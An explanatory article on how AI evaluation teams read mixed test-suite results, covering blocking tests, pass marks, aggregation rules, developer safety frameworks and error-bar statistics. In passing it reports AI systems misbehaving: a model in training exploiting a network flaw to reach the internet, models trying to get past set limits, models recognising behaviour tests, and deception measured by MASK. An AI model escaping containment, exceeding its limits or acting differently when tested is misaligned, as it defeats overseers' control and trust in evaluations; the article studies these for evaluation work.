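# How evaluation teams interpret mixed results from model test suites

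## What a test suite reports and why its results conflict

Companies that build large AI models test each one before release using a test suite, a set of tests that a team runs together on one model. Each test gives a score or a verdict, and usually some results are good and others bad. The team has mixed results when they support different conclusions about whether the model is acceptable, and someone has to interpret them as a whole before the launch.

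Mixed results are normal, if only because test suites are so large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is over 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including hacking skill and general capabilities. With that many measurements, a few would get worse even if the model had improved nearly everywhere.

### The kinds of test

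A capability test measures what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators grade the same way for every model so they can compare models. A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it refuses to write malware or claims to have finished a job it abandoned. Some behaviour tests consist of one request and one answer. In multi-turn tests, a simulated user, often another AI model, tries over many messages to steer the conversation somewhere harmful. In agentic tests, the model gets tools or a whole computer, and the testers look at what it does with them.

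Safeguard tests measure the protections around a model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. It helps to know whether these protections were on during a test, because developers often test the model without them. For example, Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure the hacking skill of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model from October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

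Fixed questions catch only the problems their writers thought of, so developers also have experts probe a model by hand (red-teaming) and run small trials with users. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people do on a task with and without the model. Early access is a looser kind of trial. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 partners before it released GPT-5.5, though the results in its system card come mostly from offline tests.

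Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in its guide to these methods that human participants are hard to standardise. It cites a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which participants' own expertise was more likely than access to a language model to affect how well they planned a biological attack. CSET also stresses that the tests are proxies. Evaluators don't carry out real attacks, so they measure related things, such as whether the model's protocols are technically sound or whether it shortens the planning.

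Not every model gets the full set of tests. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That seems reasonable, though it makes the case for a cheaper model depend more on comparison with related models.

### When a high score is bad news

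A high score is a good result on a test of a useful skill, but on a test of a dangerous skill it means that the model could do more harm, so the developer hopes for a low score.

Hacking results are hard to interpret because the skill is both useful and dangerous. Help Net Security reported that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, compared with 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who wants a model to find the holes in their own software would rank Opus first, but someone worried about criminals would reverse the order.

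Behaviour tests also differ in whether a higher score is better. A model should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, so developers test both. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat product, Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests but be useless. Readers can therefore learn very little from a pass rate across a whole suite until someone records which direction is good for each test.

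### Which results can stop a release, and who reads them

A blocking test is one whose failure stops the release until someone resolves it. With a tracked test, the team records and discusses the result, but a bad result does not by itself stop the release. Each developer decides which tests are blocking, so one company could block a release over a refusal rate that another only tracks.

For dangerous skills, developers set danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back. One example is Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A regression is a worse result than an earlier model had on the same test, so whether a result counts as a regression depends on which earlier model is the baseline. For example, on its automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than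 Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

The test team reads the results first and in the most detail, down to individual transcripts. If the developer has a safety committee, it typically makes a recommendation based on the team's summary, and the executives who decide on the release may see an even shorter summary. The public gets the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic issues one with every release and separately publishes documents such as its *Risk Report* (2026), which cover its models together.

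Outside reviewers also read the results and sometimes produce their own, but their tests usually cover less than the phrase "external testing" suggests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days under an unpaid agreement. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not try to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed all of this at the top of its post, in line with *What information should AI evaluators share?*, in which Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to state their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge the risk of bias.

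### The profile of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), opens its account of safety with the automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model to date on this audit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports more mixed results. In agentic testing, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those useful to both defenders and attackers) at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. The card's executive summary gives this ranking in words. The rates below come from a comparison of Haiku 5.5 with Anthropic's other models, which Anthropic (2026) published in October on its Transparency Hub, a set of model summaries.

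| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Whether a refusal rate is the "lowest" depends on which models are compared. Haiku 4.5 refused far less than Opus 5.5 did, so the card's comparison evidently left out Haiku.

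The two agentic results look like good news and bad news, but they may be one fact. A model that gives people the benefit of the doubt on security questions will help more honest researchers and also more attackers. That is a guess, since overall rates can't show why a model said yes. Nor is the trade inevitable. Haiku 5.5 refused many more harmful coding requests than Haiku 4.5 and still helped with more of the permitted ones, 98.9% against 88.7%. (Haiku 4.5 did leave a lot of room for improvement on both sides.)

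Results from the conversation tests varied by topic. On single requests, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly less reliable than Opus 5, mainly where people asked about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). Child safety and mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5. Election integrity results were slightly lower, but within the margin of error.

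Haiku 5.5, released in October, showed almost the reverse pattern. Help Net Security reported that it had improved on influence operations and surveillance in long conversations, but had got worse on weapons when testers used it through the API without a system prompt. These two profiles suggest that "harmlessness in conversation" is several qualities rather than one.

### Four ways for results to disagree

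Some disagreements arise because the tests measure different qualities. Opus 5.5 tried to get past the limits set for it about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). It also had the lowest refusal rate in the card's comparison. These results are compatible, because a model can stay within its limits and still be too willing to help a user who means harm. The team needs to decide which quality matters more for this release, and further testing won't settle that.

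Conflicting results are more troubling when the tests are supposed to measure the same quality. Anthropic had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery or false claims to have finished a task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than the older Sonnet 5 on seven of them, but worse on MASK, a public test of whether a model will say something it believes to be false under pressure from a user or its instructions. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the misleading behaviours but worse on MASK. Anyone who asks which model is more honest has to specify which kind of honesty they mean or argue that one of the tests measures something else.

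Test scores can also conflict with expert judgement or experience of using a model. On automated tests of chemical and biological skill, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nonetheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in that field, based on additional evidence, and gave Opus 5 the lighter safeguards. The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5*, asking why Fable needs the stricter biology filters if Opus 5 can do without them. He also complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to separate them, and that the company is left "going on vibes". He has a point about autonomy, but expert impressions still have some value even when nobody can quantify them. Experts can notice that a model loses track of what it is doing in a long project, which a set of short questions would miss.

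With useful skills, the gap between scores and experience can run the other way. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex work at a computer's command line, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. But Anthropic said the difference in actual use is smaller than the benchmarks suggest, according to Mynavi News. Impressions from use can be biased too, because customers who give quotes for a launch are not a random sample. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes one early tester who was "struggling to find anything negative to say" about Opus 5.5.

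Finally, a single result can support two interpretations. Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" variant without the usual safety training so that refusals don't hide the model's skill. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with its danger threshold for harmful manipulation. This could mean that the model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

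Both reasons are fair, but they aren't equally strong. Saturation casts doubt only on high scores. Simulated targets make a low score just as doubtful as a high one, because a simulation too unlike real people to show danger probably can't show safety either. Yet in July the company's summary for Opus 5 had reported a low result on its influence-campaign test without this caveat.

A team interpreting a figure like Opus 5.5's 81.0% first has to ask whether the result is real. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each, so the 3.3-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 equals about two requests. The team then has to ask what the result shows. The test left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, where, as Help Net Security reported, the company reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. The rate therefore describes the model alone and is a much weaker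 guide to what an attacker would encounter. Finally, the team has to ask what the developer should do about the result. The developer could retrain the model, tighten the safeguards, restrict access, or note the number and go ahead. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) while it worked on reducing how often its classifiers blocked harmless requests.

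## Setting pass marks and blocking tests in advance

A refusal rate of 81.0% is easier to act on if someone wrote down before the test what rate would be good enough. The team has to choose which tests block the release, the pass mark for each, and how to combine the results into a verdict. These choices are hard to discuss on their merits once the results are in, because everyone can see which ones would let the model through.

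### Which tests should block

A test is a good candidate for blocking if a failure would point to serious harm that the developer couldn't reverse after release. It also has to be reliable. If a blocking test keeps failing good models, people get used to dismissing its failures and will probably dismiss a real one too. New or noisy tests are better as tracked tests until the team knows how far to trust them. Teams can also make the opposite mistake of having no blocking test for a quality that matters. OpenAI had none for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

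The team should also agree on what counts as resolving a failed blocking test. Retraining the model and then passing the test clearly counts. Adding a classifier may count if the team then tests the model and classifier together. Deciding that the test was faulty is sometimes correct, but it is also the easiest option, so it makes sense to require agreement from someone outside the launch team.

Outsiders often can't see any of this. Google reported that red-team results for its Gemini 4 Argon model "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that did not reassure thezvi. Google evidently had launch criteria, but readers can't tell from the phrase how demanding they were or how easily Argon met them.

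### Absolute and relative pass marks

An absolute pass mark is a fixed figure, such as refusing 90% of harmful coding requests. A relative pass mark is based on an earlier model's score. Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused 84.3%, would fail that absolute mark but easily pass a requirement to do no worse than Haiku 4.5, which refused 66.6%. Relative marks are useful when nobody knows the right figure but people have found the old model tolerable. They are much less useful when the old model was bad.

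"No worse than the old model" is a poor rule if the team applies it literally. Two equally good models will rarely get identical scores, and the new one will come out slightly behind about half the time. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one, and they use a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. With a margin of δ, a new model passes if

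$$(p_{new} - p_{old}) - 1.96 \times SE > -\delta$$

Here $p_{new}$ and $p_{old}$ are the two models' success rates on a test where higher is better. SE is the standard error of the difference, the typical size of the error that chance introduces. If each model gets its own independent sample of $n$ requests,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_{new}(1-p_{new})}{n} + \frac{p_{old}(1-p_{old})}{n}}$$

The left side of the rule is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly the worst difference that still fits the data. Suppose the old model refuses 88% of harmful requests, the new one refuses 86%, and the margin is 3 percentage points. With 1,000 requests per model, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the lower end is about −4.9, so the new model fails. With 10,000 requests per model, the same two-point drop gives a lower end of about −2.9, and the new model just passes.

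This puts the burden of proof on the new model. Many teams instead look for a statistically clear regression and pass the model if they don't find one, which rewards small tests that couldn't have found one anyway. (For a capability test on a dangerous task the rule is reversed, and the top of the interval has to stay below +δ.)

Statistics can't determine the margin, because it depends on how much harm each extra percentage point does. If a model receives a million harmful requests, a three-point margin allows 30,000 more harmful answers than before.

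Losses within the margin can also add up. If each model may be three points worse than the last, scores can fall 15 points over five generations without any model failing. An absolute floor prevents this, and a fixed baseline limits it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a new version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, even if others came in between. Small gains in dangerous capabilities therefore add up until they trigger a new assessment, although Google decides when an increase is "material".

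The team also needs to name the baseline before it sees the scores. thezvi complained that Google's safety report sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always won. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

### Three rules for reaching a verdict

An aggregation rule turns many test results into one score, ranking or verdict. The strictest simple rule requires a model to pass every test. It suits tests of separate serious harms, because handling biology questions well does not make up for leaking passwords.

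Under a compensatory rule, a strong result may offset a weak one. An average works this way, and so does a committee that weighs "the overall picture" without stating its weights. Compensation is sensible for ordinary quality, since a customer might accept slightly worse prose for much better code. It is harder to defend for safety risks, because an attacker will exploit the model's weakest safeguard.

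The remaining option is to let the worst result set the verdict. With pass-or-fail tests, this is the same as requiring every test to pass. When tests instead give levels such as low, medium and high, one bad result raises the rating for the whole category but does not necessarily stop the release.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI rated GPT-4o for persuasion in 2024 using thresholds it had registered beforehand. OpenAI compared the model's persuasiveness with that of human-written articles, human audio clips and human conversations. It rated voice as low risk, but text "marginally" crossed from low into medium, and OpenAI rated persuasion as medium overall.

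I would be easy to imagine a committee averaging a low and a barely medium result and calling the total low.

Someone who wanted to sway readers could use text, so the low result for voice would not have protected anyone. The weakness of the "medium" rating is that it doesn't show how close the result was to the threshold, since OpenAI would have used the same label if both text and voice had landed well inside the medium range. Samadi argues that people are more likely to repeat the label than the word "marginally". Persuasion is no longer among the categories in OpenAI's framework, which Samadi lists as biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

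### A worked example with twenty tests

Requiring a model to pass every test can block sound models more often than teams expect. If a suite has twenty independent tests, and each one wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, a sound model has about a 64% chance of failing at least one.

A sound model with a 0.95 chance of passing each of twenty tests has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 0.36, of passing them all. A rule that requires it to pass all twenty would block it about 64% of the time.

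Now suppose the model needs to pass only 18 of the 20 tests. It qualifies with no failures (probability 0.358), one failure (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377) or two failures (190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ = 0.189, where 190 is the number of possible pairs of failed tests). These probabilities add up to about 0.925, so the rule blocks the sound model about 7.5% of the time.

Suppose a model has one real defect, which one of the twenty tests catches 90% of the time. Each of the other nineteen tests fails the model 5% of the time by accident. If the model must pass all twenty, it gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.04, so the rule blocks it about 96% of the time.

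Under "18 of 20", the defective model is blocked only if at least three tests fail. If the relevant test catches the defect, at least two of the other nineteen must also fail by accident, which has a probability of 0.245. If the relevant test misses it, at least three of the others must fail by accident, which has a probability of 0.067. The total probability of blocking the model is 0.9 × 0.245 + 0.1 × 0.067, or about 23%. The defective model is therefore released more than three times out of four, usually after the relevant test has caught the defect.

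Neither rule is very good. "All must pass" catches the defect, but it blocks so many sound models that it is only one and a half times as likely to block the defective model as a sound one. A team could do better by blocking any model that fails the test for the serious defect and allowing up to two failures among the other nineteen tests.

| Rule | Sound model blocked | Defective model blocked |
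|---|---|---|
| All 20 must pass | 64% | 96% |
| At least 18 of 20 must pass | 7.5% | 23% |
| The relevant test must pass, plus at least 17 of the other 19 | 11% | 91% |

However, the team has to know which test matters. If it makes the wrong test blocking, the mixed rule stops the defective model only about 25% of the time.

Real tests aren't independent either. Several may share a grading model or use similar prompts, so they tend to fail together. In an extreme case, the twenty tests form five groups of four, and all four tests in a group always give the same result. Because tests then fail four at a time, "all must pass" and "18 of 20" both block the sound model whenever any group fails, which happens 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the time. False alarms are then much less likely under the strict rule, and three times as likely under the tolerant rule, than if the tests were independent.

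When tests tend to fail together, a rule that tolerates a few failures can also help catch real problems. Suppose a model must pass at least 18 of 20 tests, and all four tests in one group detect a defect together 90% of the time. The rule then blocks the defective model about 92% of the time. Before deciding how many failures to allow, a team should therefore check which tests have tended to fail together on earlier models.

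### How the developers word their criteria

The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish for severe risks define danger thresholds mainly in words rather than test scores.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. A model crosses it if it fully replaces Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if Anthropic judges that AI progress has doubled in speed and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a ninefold yearly gain in effective computing becomes an 81-fold gain. The baseline is whichever is faster, the rate Anthropic would have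 expected or the best rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a threshold has been crossed. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its own risk assessments are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve an assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

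An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more like a rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if either its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had added the required safeguards and done a follow-up assessment. "Sufficiently far away" still required judgement, but a reader could ask which of the two conditions a release had met.

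Anthropic says it retreated from unilateral commitments because, if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the company for giving up its commitment to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei responded with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. Those sacrifices are real, but they don't answer Calvin's question about what would bind Anthropic next time, because they only show how it has used its discretion so far.

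Google uses "alert thresholds", which a model is supposed to reach before it reaches a danger threshold. They can be based on both test results and expert assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the danger is and prepare a response. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the danger still distant, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be easier than the real task, but it also means that Google can respond to an alert by making the next one harder to trigger.

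Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Its rules for models past a danger threshold are also partly compensatory, because Google can accept lower security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) outweigh the risks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* divides the evidence between a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation,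 which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also depends partly on what Samadi, following OpenAI's wording, calls "holistic judgement".

In all three frameworks, rivals can affect the requirements a model must meet. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it believes the lead is significant. Google considers what other public models can already do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

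thezvi sees a general trend towards running many tests and then deciding "how it looks". He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He has found the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

### OpenAI's reviews by stage

A single decision just before launch comes too late for some risks, because a model can do damage during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

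OpenAI relies on containment during research, so some of the most important blocking tests at this stage check the containment rather than the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, reports that the training environments for frontier models no longer have live internet access and that staff can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. On 20 September, a model in training had used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

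Once employees use a model, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get around restrictions. Behaviour tests for those problems therefore need to block internal deployment, whereas a test of how much the model helps outside criminals could reasonably wait until external deployment. Google similarly requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, but also applies its safeguards for automated AI research to high-risk internal use.

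The stages set when someone must make a decision, but they leave open much of what a model must show to pass each review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing its framework for them.

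### Fixed criteria and ageing tests

One reason to fix criteria in advance is to reduce bias, since people who want to launch a model will find it easier to accept a pass mark it has already met. Another is trust, since outsiders can check a company against a criterion only if it was set before the result. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards aren't ready.

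Developers reply that tests go out of date faster than rules do. Benchmarks become saturated, and newer models may behave well in behaviour tests because they recognise them as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that the company keeps some tests fixed across model generations to detect regressions, but that scenarios which look realistic to one model can look artificial to the next.

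Thresholds also change over time. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In its August risk report, it listed updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. The company publishes each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect, so readers can at least see when a threshold has changed.

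OpenAI has proposed a measure that might last longer than a benchmark because it doesn't run out of questions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested industry-wide capability limits based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without any change in its perplexity.

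A team can reasonably fix its list of tests for the next model, even though tests age too quickly to fix one for the next three years. A few weeks before a release, the team knows which tests are saturated and which model is the natural baseline, so it can record the blocking tests, margins and aggregation rule in a dated document. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4o by registering its persuasion thresholds before seeing the results. If a test then turns out to be broken, the team can still overrule it, but it has to explain why to people who can see the original pass mark.

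## Telling a real difference from chance

When the scores arrive, a few will fall short of the pass marks already on record, and a few will be lower than the old model's. The team first needs to find out whether such a result would probably recur with different questions of the same kind. A test contains only a small sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and a model can get an unlucky sample.

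### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, set out the basic method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and much later work either builds on it or argues with it. He treats the items in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. The team wants to know the model's pass rate on the whole pool, but sees only its rate $p$ on the $n$ items it drew. If the items are independent, the standard error of that rate is

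$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that passes 180 of 200 items has a pass rate of 90%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 86% to 94%. If the team kept drawing new sets of 200 items, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

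### One regression, two verdicts

Suppose the new model passes 172 of the 200 items (86%), and the old model passed 180 (90%), a drop of four percentage points. If each model had answered its own separate sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, using the formula in the previous section. The drop is then about 1.2 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −10.4 to +2.4 points. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time (a p-value of 0.22), so a team that looks only for clear regressions would pass the new model.

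But both models answered the same 200 items, so the team can compare them item by item.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 170 | 10 |
| Old model fails | 2 | 18 |

The models agree on 188 items, which don't help the team judge which model is better. That leaves 12 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.019. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is the exact version of McNemar's test for paired results.

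The conclusion changes because both models answered the same items, so the new model can't have scored lower just by getting harder ones. The first calculation allowed for that possibility by treating the items as separate samples. Miller's paired formula subtracts one model's score from the other's on every item and takes the standard error of those differences. Here that is 1.7 points instead of 3.2, and the interval for the change becomes −7.4 to −0.6.

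Pairing helps only to the extent that the two models fail the same items. If they had failed completely different items, their totals could still have been 180 and 172, but the disagreements would have split 28 to 20, giving a p-value of about 0.31. An outsider who has only the two totals therefore can't run the paired test.

A p-value of 0.04 is also fairly weak evidence. If the new model had passed one more of the ten items it lost, the split would be 9 to 2 and the p-value 0.065. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also points out that a p-value below 0.05 does not establish that a difference is real, large or important. The interval is more useful because it shows that the true drop could be trivial or as large as seven points. With the three-point margin from the previous section, the new model fails under either analysis, since both intervals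 extend below −3. The choice of analysis matters most to teams that approve a model unless they find a clear regression.

Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests and looks like the better model until Miller adds confidence intervals.

| Test | Items | Galleon minus Dreadnought | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
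| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school maths in many languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically clear, and the other two comparisons are unresolved. Miller goes a little too far in concluding that a careful analyst would tend towards the opposite of the first impression. Most of the HumanEval interval still lies on Dreadnought's side, and 164 items are too few to settle a three-point gap. By his own formula, a test needs about 970 independent items to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time, even under fairly favourable assumptions.

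### Questions that come in groups

MGSM has 2,500 items but a wide interval, because it consists of 250 problems, each in several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which can be written as

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average, and $g$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the deviations from the average within each group, then squares each group's total. If items in a group tend to score above or below average together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. In results from real Anthropic models, the correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about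 only 588 passages.

For planning, a simpler formula is enough. If each group has $m$ items, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a group are (0 for no more alike than any other items, 1 for identical). *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this against real results, using school maths problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A small maths model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

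Correcting afterwards works badly when there are very few groups, because the data then give little information about how much groups differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier results and using it to widen the interval raised this to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. The size of the problem also depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, tasks from the same repository were only slightly alike, so 40 tasks from just two repositories were still about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

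Groups could overturn the paired result above. If all ten items that only the old model passed were versions of one scenario, the new model has got worse at one thing, and the p-value of 0.04 is meaningless. (The team should still look at that scenario.)

### Small tests and zero failures

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised tests are too small for this approximation. In their simulations of 100-item tests with known true pass rates, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the results, also fell short. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, an older method designed for proportions.

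An error of 2.5 points in coverage is much smaller than the error Qiu found with grouped questions, so a team that can fix only one problem should usually correct for grouping. But the simulations covered true pass rates from 0% to 100%, and the bell-curve formula is least accurate near the ends, where many safety results fall. If a model passes 20 items out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

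Arawjo (2026) ran his own simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He also advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, but he found a simpler method for paired pass-or-fail data that was more reliable than the one Bowyer and colleagues proposed. His software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The most tempting result of all is a test with no failures. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 independent trials. The highest failure rate that the team can't exclude at the 95% level is the one that would give a clean run 5% of the time:

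$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be about 1%. That would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests, so 300 clean trials offer little reassurance about a common request. To exclude a rate above one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean trials.

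The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the bound is nearly 10%. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) reports a test that asked 15 models to edit a pay stub, mostly ten times per wording. Even when a model refuses all ten times, the Wilson interval for its compliance rate reaches 28%, and the ten repetitions cover only one financial scenario.

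### Variation between repeated runs

A model run twice on the same test will usually get two different scores. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified using two sets of agent software and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran each model once could easily mistake such a difference for progress or a regression.

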